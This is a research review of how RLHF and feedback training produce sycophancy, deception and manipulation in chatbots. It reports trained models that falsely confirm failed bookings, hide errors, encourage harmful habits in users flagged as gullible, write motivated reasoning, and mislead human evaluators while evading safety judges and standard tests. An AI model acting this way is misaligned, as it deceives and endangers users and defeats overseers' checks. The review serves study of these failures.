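Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model agree more often than it did before. They start from the formula for the best possible policy, which multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(reward / β) and then rescales. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and sort the starting model's possible replies into those that agree and those that correct the user. Training increases the share that agree exactly when

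average of exp(r / β) over agreeing replies > average of exp(r / β) over correcting replies

where likelier replies count for more in each average. If the KL penalty is strong enough that training changes the policy only slightly, the condition becomes simpler, and agreement grows when agreeing replies have the higher average reward.

With a weaker penalty, a few replies with very high rewards can make agreement more common even if agreeing has a lower average reward than correcting. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and every correction has a reward of 0.5. Nine in ten agreeing replies have a reward of 0, and the tenth is lavish praise with a reward of 2. The average reward for agreeing is only 0.2, and training with β = 2 lowers agreement slightly, to 19%. With β = 0.5, the praise becomes exp(4), or about 55, times as likely before rescaling, and agreement rises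 to 37%.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward back to people's choices. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting reply matter. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the choices accurately, the average log-odds of those comparisons determine which kind of reply has the higher average reward. Agreeing replies can therefore win most pairs and still have the lower average reward. For example, if they get 55% of the votes in nine pairs and 5% in a tenth, the log-odds are 0.20 for each of the nine and −2.94 for the tenth. The total is negative, so the reward model gives correcting replies a higher reward on average.

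The paper conjectures, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the replies, because the judge then always shares the prompt writer's misconceptions. Users rated replies to their own prompts in the feedback behind OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, whereas annotators often judge replies to other people's prompts.

Researchers tested how often existing reward models score agreement above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts made sycophancy more common, and increasingly so as the number of drafts grew. On the others, the same procedure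 made it rarer. The reward models therefore usually scored correcting replies higher, but they were wrong often enough for training to do harm.

The proposed remedy subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false belief. In the example with β = 0.5, subtracting about 0.43 would keep agreement at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this changes the trained policy less than any other way of preventing an increase in agreement. But it requires a program that can reliably recognise agreement, and they have not trained a model this way.

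Comparisons may not be the only source of the problem. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models, from those trained only to predict text to finished assistants. One form, giving up an answer when the user objects, was largely absent from the text-prediction models and present in every version with further training. That training includes imitating good replies as well as learning from preferences, so the result does not isolate the effect of preferences. The paper also found another form of sycophancy with a different origin.

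### Eleven models compared with human advice

A wrong answer to a factual question is easy to identify, but users also ask whether they treated a friend badly, which usually has no agreed answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. They tested 11 models on three sets of prompts:

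- For 3,027 requests for personal advice, they compared the models' replies with popular answers on Reddit and advice from newspaper columnists. The models affirmed the user's actions far more often.
- They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by authors whom the forum had judged to be at fault. The models sided with the author in 51% of cases.
- They collected 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models affirmed 47% of them on average.

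One forum user hung bags of rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top comment explained that parks without bins expect visitors to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable". Chatbots often express approval less effusively. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. One model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

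The study's best-known figure is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", a wording repeated in press reports such as *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The paper's charts show differences in percentage points, although the wording suggests a relative increase. On the advice questions, people affirmed the user 39% of the time, so a relative increase of 49% would put the models at 58%. Counts in a preprint of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), put the models' average at about 87%, more than twice the rate for people.

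However, these percentages leave out most of the replies. The researchers had GPT-4o label each reply and kept only those that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's action, because human annotators could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. On the advice questions, this excluded 57% to 86% of replies, depending on the model, and 68% of the human ones. Across all replies to these questions, the models explicitly approved about 25% of the time and explicitly disapproved about 3% of the time, compared with 12% and 19% for people. The models were still more sycophantic, but they differed from people mainly in how rarely they explicitly disapproved.

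The forum had judged every author in the test to be at fault. The models sided with 51% of them, and a model that answered at random would have sided with 50%. The models therefore often disagreed with the forum, but the test included no posts by blameless authors, so it cannot show that the models favoured the user. The advice questions are better evidence of that.

Results also varied widely between models. In the preprint, the share of harmful acts that a model affirmed ranged from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which developers have since replaced.

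### What agreement did to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum. In one of these conflicts, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Forum users had judged the writer to be at fault in all four, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that took one side or the other, wrote a message to the other person in the conflict and answered questions about how they felt.

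In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot, GPT-4o, to regard the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, and to be polite and empathetic in both cases.

The table shows the estimated effect of the agreeing reply compared with the disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

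| | Imagined conflict, varying the tone | Imagined conflict, varying the stated author | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Wish to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to make amends combined three questions, about apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Willingness fell by 10% in the live chat and by 21% and 28% in the imagined conflicts. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

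How right people felt and how willing they were to make amends depended on whose side the reply took, not on whether its tone was warm and informal. A chatbot that agrees in a neutral voice may therefore do as much harm as a gushing one. Telling participants that a person had written the AI's reply did not change these effects either, although they trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it.

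One possible reason for the effect is that the agreeing chatbot rarely brought up the other person's perspective. In the live chats, it did so in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the disapproving chatbot. Participants did not seem to notice the bias. About 7% of those who had talked to the agreeing chatbot spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had talked to the disapproving one.

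### Why developers have a reason to keep it

Participants trusted the agreeing replies more, rated them higher and were more inclined to come back for advice. A developer who chose between two versions of a chatbot by users' ratings and return visits would therefore pick the agreeing one, which made people less willing to apologise. Training on the ratings would also favour agreeing replies. The gap in rated quality was only about half a point in the live chat, but training can amplify small gaps, as it does when slightly more users prefer short answers.

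Later ratings are unlikely to correct this. A user whose chatbot talked her out of apologising may never learn that an apology would have ended the quarrel, and the friend who was waiting for one never saw the chat, so cannot rate it.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem and suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before release. However, their experiments measured what people said they would do, not what they later did or whether they kept paying for a product. Public embarrassment also gives companies a reason to act, as it did when OpenAI withdrew its update.

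### Agreement compared with neutrality

The main weakness of the experiments is that the comparison chatbot disapproved of the user's behaviour instead of staying neutral, so the difference of 1.03 points in the live chat combines the effects of agreement and criticism. If a neutral conversation would have left people halfway between the two groups, agreement would account for only half of the difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral comparison and explain that people often interpreted neutral replies as approval.

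It is also unclear who was right in the live chats. The researchers asked for conflicts in which either side might have a reasonable case, and they heard only one side, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. There is a verdict on who was right in the imagined conflicts, but it comes from the users of one forum and covers only four stories.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng accepted that the experiments show a causal effect but raised questions about their method and interpretation. In a reply published under the same title, the researchers conceded that any single human standard is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the conflict, and got similar results using the judgements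 of paid crowdworkers. They left open whether friends would agree more often or less.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral chatbot for comparison, with a second pass of the model to remove validating language from its replies. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeing chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a conversation with the neutral one did. The questions differed from those in the *Science* paper, so this result does not directly contradict it, but it suggests that some of the large effects there came from the criticism.

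The same team, which included Cheng, also ran the longest experiment so far. Over three weeks, participants discussed personal matters in 12 sessions with an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group did not use a chatbot. The 1,364 participants chose topics where they were considering something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that agreement could do harm.

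After three weeks, people with the agreeing chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). They also came 0.37 points closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice. They did not spend less time with other people, become less open to being wrong or feel less understood by others. The effects were small, and the researchers had classed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. The study was also too short to show whether the effects would grow or fade over years of use.

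In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the agreeing chatbot, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say its advice was the most useful.

### Warnings and excessive flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, repeated the live chat with 2,610 people to test whether a warning would make them discount what a sycophantic chatbot told them. Everyone talked to the agreeing chatbot, and some saw a permanent banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, but had no clear effect on how right they felt or how willing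 they were to make amends.

The study cannot rule out a small benefit. The researchers decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter, but their margin of error includes a reduction of up to about 0.2 in how strongly participants felt they were in the right. The experiment also cannot confirm the original effect of agreement, because all participants talked to the same chatbot.

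The 2026 paper *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* summarises experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards, and thought the agreeable replies were better.

People do not always like more agreement. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. In most situations, they found the extremely flattering replies less warm than moderately supportive ones. The exception was personal relationship conflicts, where warmth ratings rose again at the most flattering level. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) also notes that the effect of agreement on trust depends on the task and on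 how the chatbot expresses it. Ratings may therefore discourage crude flattery in many situations but still reward it in quarrels between friends or partners, where it can affect the other person.

### How often deployed models do it

Published rates of sycophancy differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways of measuring it and criticise the field for not studying whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. The rate can depend on the definition even within one study. Fanous and colleagues (2025) found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, but the user's objection turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only 14.7%.

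The best evidence from ordinary use is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000, each from a different user, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It used a classifier based on another Claude model to detect signs of sycophancy, such as undeserved praise or failure to maintain a position under pressure. The classifier flagged 9% of these conversations as sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones.

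Claude was sycophantic 18% of the time when users pushed back, compared with 9% when they didn't. Users pushed back most often about relationships. Some gave a lot of one-sided detail, and Claude then agreed that the other person was in the wrong.

These rates are not comparable with the 51% in the *Science* paper, because Anthropic counted all requests for guidance, including those from users who had done nothing wrong. They also depend on a classifier from the same model family as Claude, which may miss the kinds of agreement that Claude fails to detect. Anthropic checked only a small subset of its results by hand.

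To train its next models, Anthropic created artificial conversations about relationships, based on the ways users push back. The model wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution, so the score did not depend on users' approval. The halved rate that Anthropic reports for Opus 4.7 comes from a deliberately difficult test, in which the model continued real conversations where earlier versions had already been sycophantic. Sycophancy also fell on subjects other than relationships. However, many things changed between the two models, and Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement.

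## Training on simulated users, some of them easily led

When a chatbot is rewarded for high ratings, influencing the people who rate it can work as well as serving them. Agreeing with them is one way to do this, but the training doesn't rule out others. A travel assistant can get a thumbs-up by booking the right flight, or by falsely telling the customer that it has. If the customer rates the reply straight away, both earn the same reward. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object exploited a camera angle in a similar way, but a chatbot can use language and often has information about the person rating it.

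As with the hand, the model doesn't need to plan to deceive, because training reinforces any misleading reply that happens to earn a higher rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far this can go by training chatbots on ratings from simulated users.

### Four simulated services

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters that had already been through safety training. Because companies usually get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply and not a comparison of two, they used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples. Each round of training had four steps:

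1. The chatbot replied to simulated users, who each had a different problem.
2. Another language model, which had instructions about what the user wanted, predicted the user's rating from 1 to 10.
3. The sixteenth of conversations with the highest ratings counted as thumbs-up and the sixteenth with the lowest as thumbs-down. The software discarded the rest.
4. KTO made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely.

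The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so the chatbot was never given the same one twice and could not succeed by memorising answers.

In the therapy-like setting, users described a temptation such as gambling, drinking or theft, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. The chatbot stopped mentioning the harm and began to encourage them. One user, a pharmacist who kept buying lottery tickets, was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for more. The trained chatbot compared this to a temporary loan and advised her how to avoid being noticed.

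In the booking setting, the booking tool always returned an error, which the user could not see. Users gave low ratings to replies that mentioned the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

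Users in the third setting were undecided about a risky act, such as trying a cigarette or neglecting their medication. After the chatbot's reply, a language model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and far more users went ahead.

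In the fourth setting, users asked political questions that revealed their views. The original model already tended to agree with them, and training strengthened this tendency until the chatbot endorsed even extreme positions.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, which surprised the researchers. KTO can only reinforce replies that the model writes, and the original model behaved well in almost all of these situations. Small differences between harmless replies, such as slightly more sympathy for the user's wish, were apparently enough to start the shift towards harmful behaviour.

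### When 2% of users reward encouragement

Probably not everyone who tells a chatbot about a gambling problem wants encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Some were "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval, while the others gave higher ratings to sound advice. Before replying, the chatbot could read notes about the user, similar to a commercial chatbot's memory. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

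Even when only 2% of users were easily led, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Two users with almost identical stories got opposite replies if the notes described their characters differently.

Some invented ratings show why such a small group can matter. Suppose gameable users give encouragement a 9 and a warning a 3, while everyone else gives encouragement a 2 and a warning an 8. The average rating is then

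- 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 3 = 7.90 if the chatbot warns everyone
- 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14 if it encourages everyone
- 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02 if it encourages only the gameable users

A chatbot that cannot tell users apart gets the best ratings by warning them all, and the minority's ratings make no difference to its behaviour. Once it can tell them apart, it can raise the minority's ratings without lowering the majority's. The same ability lets a chatbot give short answers to people who like them. The notes in the prompt are enough for this, without a separate reward model for each user.

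The word "gullible" in the notes could have prompted the chatbot to treat those users differently, so the researchers tried other cues in groups where half the users were gameable. In one test, the only cue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to use the colour faster than it had learned to use the description of character. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may at first make a model more careful.

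In another test, there were no notes and both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could learn who was gameable only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. Imperfect targeting therefore also harms people who never rewarded the behaviour. With the invented ratings above, encouragement has the higher expected rating whenever the user is more than 50% likely to be gameable, so some users who aren't gameable will get it by mistake.

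### Why average scores and standard tests miss it

In the invented example, targeting raises the average rating from 7.90 to 8.02, which a developer would probably take for a small improvement. The average rate of harmful replies is just as uninformative, since it would be only 2% even if every reply to a gameable user were harmful. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would then find two such replies on average, and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

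A fixed set of test prompts can miss the behaviour if none contains the cue. Williams and colleagues compare the behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model, but here ordinary training on ratings creates the trigger.

They gave their trained models two sycophancy tests from the 2023 study by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. In one, the user suggests an answer to a quiz question. In the other, the user asks for feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution and may mention liking it. A third test measured how often the models completed sentences with toxic language. Training often had no effect on the scores, even when all users were gameable. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

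The tests did not put the models in situations where the behaviour would appear. The behaviour carried over to new problems of the same kind, and sometimes to a different setting, so what the models had learned was not too narrow to show up elsewhere. For example, the model trained to give advice on risky acts consistently lied about bookings.

More suitable tests now exist. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The researchers measured both how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and decisions changed. Such a test could still miss manipulation targeted at vulnerable people if it included few of them or reported only averages.

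### Safety data and a filtering judge

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. However, it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, sometimes beyond those of the original model. A developer who relied on these tests might conclude that the remedy had worked.

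The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. A fourth version used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to discourage users from booking at all. One user wanted to fly to Bali and had said they were nervous about monkeys at the temples. In its private notes, the filtered model planned to acknowledge the worry and suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys. It did not plan to mention that the flight search had failed. Customers who decide against a trip may never suspect anything, whereas they would discover a false confirmation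 when they found they had no ticket.

In this test, the judge let many of the subtler replies through, even though it could see the failed booking and its instructions explained that hiding an error from the user was deception. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. If the judge removes everything above a certain level of harm, and more harmful conversations get higher ratings, the highest-rated examples left will be those just below the limit. Training on them pushes the model towards the limit and, evidently, past it.

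### Reasons that fit the reward

The researchers also asked a trained therapy model to write out its reasoning before replying. In one example, a man who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier asked whether a small dose would help him stay awake at work. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model reasoned that he could keep his job only by taking the drug, and told him to take it. The same model reminded him of the consequences and suggested exercise or meditation when the notes described him as willing to examine his addiction.

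The reasoning almost always appealed to the user's own good, even when this was absurd. In an extreme case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took the drug, yet only one of 20 replies advised against it. The reasoning for another reply reversed the doctors' warning, so that he would die without the drug.

Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do. The model had not written out any reasoning during training, so the ratings had not shaped these arguments directly. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) later found that such reasoning increased during training in all five tasks studied, including choices between a small payment now and a larger one later.

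The model's written reasoning is weak evidence that it planned to manipulate users. Earlier research showed that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer. The researchers also told the model to keep asking itself why it wanted each goal, which may have encouraged it to invent dramatic motives. But the examples show that asking a model to think before it answers is not a reliable safeguard, because training can shape the reasoning to fit the rewarded behaviour.

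### How realistic were the users?

The experiments involved no real people. The authors acknowledge that some of the feedback was artificial, particularly where the booking tool always failed and the risky acts always turned out well. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can develop, not to estimate how common it is, and that it can develop even if only a small minority of users would give such feedback. Training a chatbot on real people's ratings in these situations would also have been expensive and perhaps unethical.

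The result seems to hold for other models. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful, although the researchers had spent less time tuning the training for them. Another training method gave similar results but was slower and less reliable. All these models are far weaker than the leading chatbots of 2026, which may be better at recognising vulnerable users but have also had more safety training.

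The cues are a bigger problem for the 2% result. In the simulation, the notes separated the two kinds of user cleanly, and everyone in a group had the same taste. With the invented ratings, targeting a user raises the expected rating only if that user is more likely than not to be gameable. When 2% of users are gameable, a cue must be at least 49 times as common among them as among the others to raise the chance that a user is gameable to 50%. A favourite colour that perfectly separates the groups meets this condition, but a lonely or anxious tone probably doesn't. Several weak cues together might, especially in a long chat history, and the cues can be weaker if other users hardly mind the encouragement. Real ratings are also rare, so a chatbot would have fewer examples to learn from.

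Simulated users differ from real ones in conversation too. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that real users are less sycophantic than the chatbots they talk to, while simulated users are more so. Simulated users also become more sycophantic as a conversation goes on, while real users change only slightly. This matters more for the two settings with longer conversations than for the therapy and political experiments, which needed only one reply and a rating. But it is a reason to doubt that a language model playing a user will react as a person would.

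Evidence from real users is indirect. In their 2026 study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. This suggests that a vulnerable minority exists, though it is considerably smaller than 2% if only severe cases count. Vulnerable users were also more likely to have conversations that could distort their beliefs or decisions. This does not show that Claude had learned to target them, because people in a crisis ask for different things, which could explain the difference.

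Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging dangerous acts occurred on companion apps, such as Chai, that are known to use feedback from users. We can't tell from a few cases whether the use of feedback was the cause, particularly as such apps may attract more people in distress.

### Human judges with a few minutes to decide

Paid annotators are harder to target than users, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. It can only exploit weaknesses that many annotators share, such as a lack of time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with real people, and Williams and colleagues cite it as support for their own results.

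In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether the model they were judging had undergone reward training.

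The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators tended to write a few easy tests themselves. The table shows how the evaluators' judgements changed.

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
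|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. On the reading task, both the original and the trained model invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing, and one evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of its made-up statistics. The trained model also stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness does not explain the result.

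Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much this reveals about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they report that the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not check its answers because they did not see the story at all. A persuasive argument was the main thing left to reward. When they reran the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

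Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the two reading experiments with full stories, a newer model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, whereas in the original setup it had fallen while the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model did not learn to answer correctly, but the newer model or the written reasoning may also have helped remove the reward hacking. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, where the cuts were less severe.

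Wen and colleagues defend the setup in a reply included in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that developers with little computing power often cut long texts, and that real judges do not have time to check a long article either. The second point is reasonable, but their paper did not mention the cuts and presented the setup as standard practice.

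The study still shows that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people when the reward carries little information about which answers are right. The effect may be much smaller when the model can get more reward by being correct. Carroll, who co-wrote both the critique and the paper with simulated users, does not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But the critique removes some of the support that the simulated-user paper drew from Wen and colleagues.

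### When preferences themselves can change

In the simulations, each user's taste was fixed, and the chatbot exploited it. A chatbot that talks to someone for months might also change what that person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines training in that case. In one of its examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast food. The assistant learns to soothe her worries about her health, because this satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and is truly content, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

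A second example puts numbers on the problem. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he hates them, so the first one has a reward of −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he then gives each further one +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, the total after n conspiracy theories is

−100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100 × (n − 2)

Showing them produces no net gain or loss at the second step and a net gain from the third step onward. The total depends on which Bob judges, as the table shows.

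| Conspiracy theories shown | Bob judges each as it happens | The original Bob judges all | The final Bob judges all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +300 |
| 5 | +300 | −500 | +500 |

Recommender systems that train on clicks resemble the first column of totals, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that RLHF is closer to the last column. People judge a reply after reading it, so the reward comes from someone it has already influenced. By this measure, influencing Bob is rewarded from the first step.

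Relying on the original preferences avoids this problem but creates others. If Bob had been a believer when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him a believer even if he later had doubts. Another character, Derek, dreams of becoming a poet but would hate the life. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

Making the system consider only the next moment does not solve the problem either. Clickbait gets a click now and reduces trust later, so a short-sighted system will use it and one that looks further ahead may not. But looking further ahead also gives a system time to make up for what it loses at first by changing someone, as with Bob.

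We cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the influence is bad. The same rewards could apply to a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them. Someone has to decide which changes in preferences are legitimate, and people disagree about that.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals for a system that can change people's preferences. All of them either risk unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious goal allows the system to act only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would consider the result at least as good as that of doing nothing. In Bob's case, the system must leave him alone.

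## Training a model to persuade

The chatbots trained on simulated users learned to influence people although nobody had asked them to. Other researchers have made persuasion the explicit goal, which makes the effect of the reward easier to see because they can ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind.

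About 77,000 people in the UK took part. Each rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, usually chatted with a language model instructed to argue for that position, and then rated their agreement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers used 707 issues and 19 models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. They measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between people who had a persuasive chat and a control group who did not. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message.

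### A reward for changing minds

To build a reward for persuasion, the researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with measurements of how much each person's opinion had shifted. They then trained a version of GPT-4o to predict this shift from the conversation so far. In new chats, the persuading model wrote at least 12 drafts of each reply, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted shift.

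Chai had used the same method to lengthen conversations. The researchers used the reward for persuasion to select replies, not for reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows only the effect of selection.

They tested the method on two open Llama models. The method made the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, raising its effect from roughly 6 points to 9. The table compares this with the other changes they tried.

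| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies (open models) | +2.32 |
| Reward model picks the replies (commercial models) | +0.63 |
| Model imitates about 9,000 persuasive chats | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, not just "be persuasive" | +2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing in the model's original training | +1.59 |
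| Personal information about the user | +0.43 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 51% from training and 27% from prompting. These gains are relative, so the 27% is a rise from 8.34 to 10.60 points. The commercial models may have gained less from the reward model because it was choosing among similar drafts.

A developer's ordinary training can affect a model's persuasiveness more than its size does. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing. The more persuasive version dates from 27 March 2025, so it is probably the late-March version that OpenAI later considered too flattering. The experiments do not show whether flattery helped it persuade.

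Which kind of training works best is still uncertain. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 people read texts on ten political questions. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate persuasive arguments made it more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments, with a variant of DPO, added only 0.03, which was not statistically significant. The pairs came from an existing collection of arguments, and participants could not reply to the texts, so this test of preference training differs from choosing among drafts in a live chat.

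### Why the more persuasive settings were less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to use one of eight persuasion strategies. Using facts and evidence worked best. Appealing to the user's moral values and listening at length before arguing both did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Strategies that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with an extra shift of 0.3 points in users' opinions.

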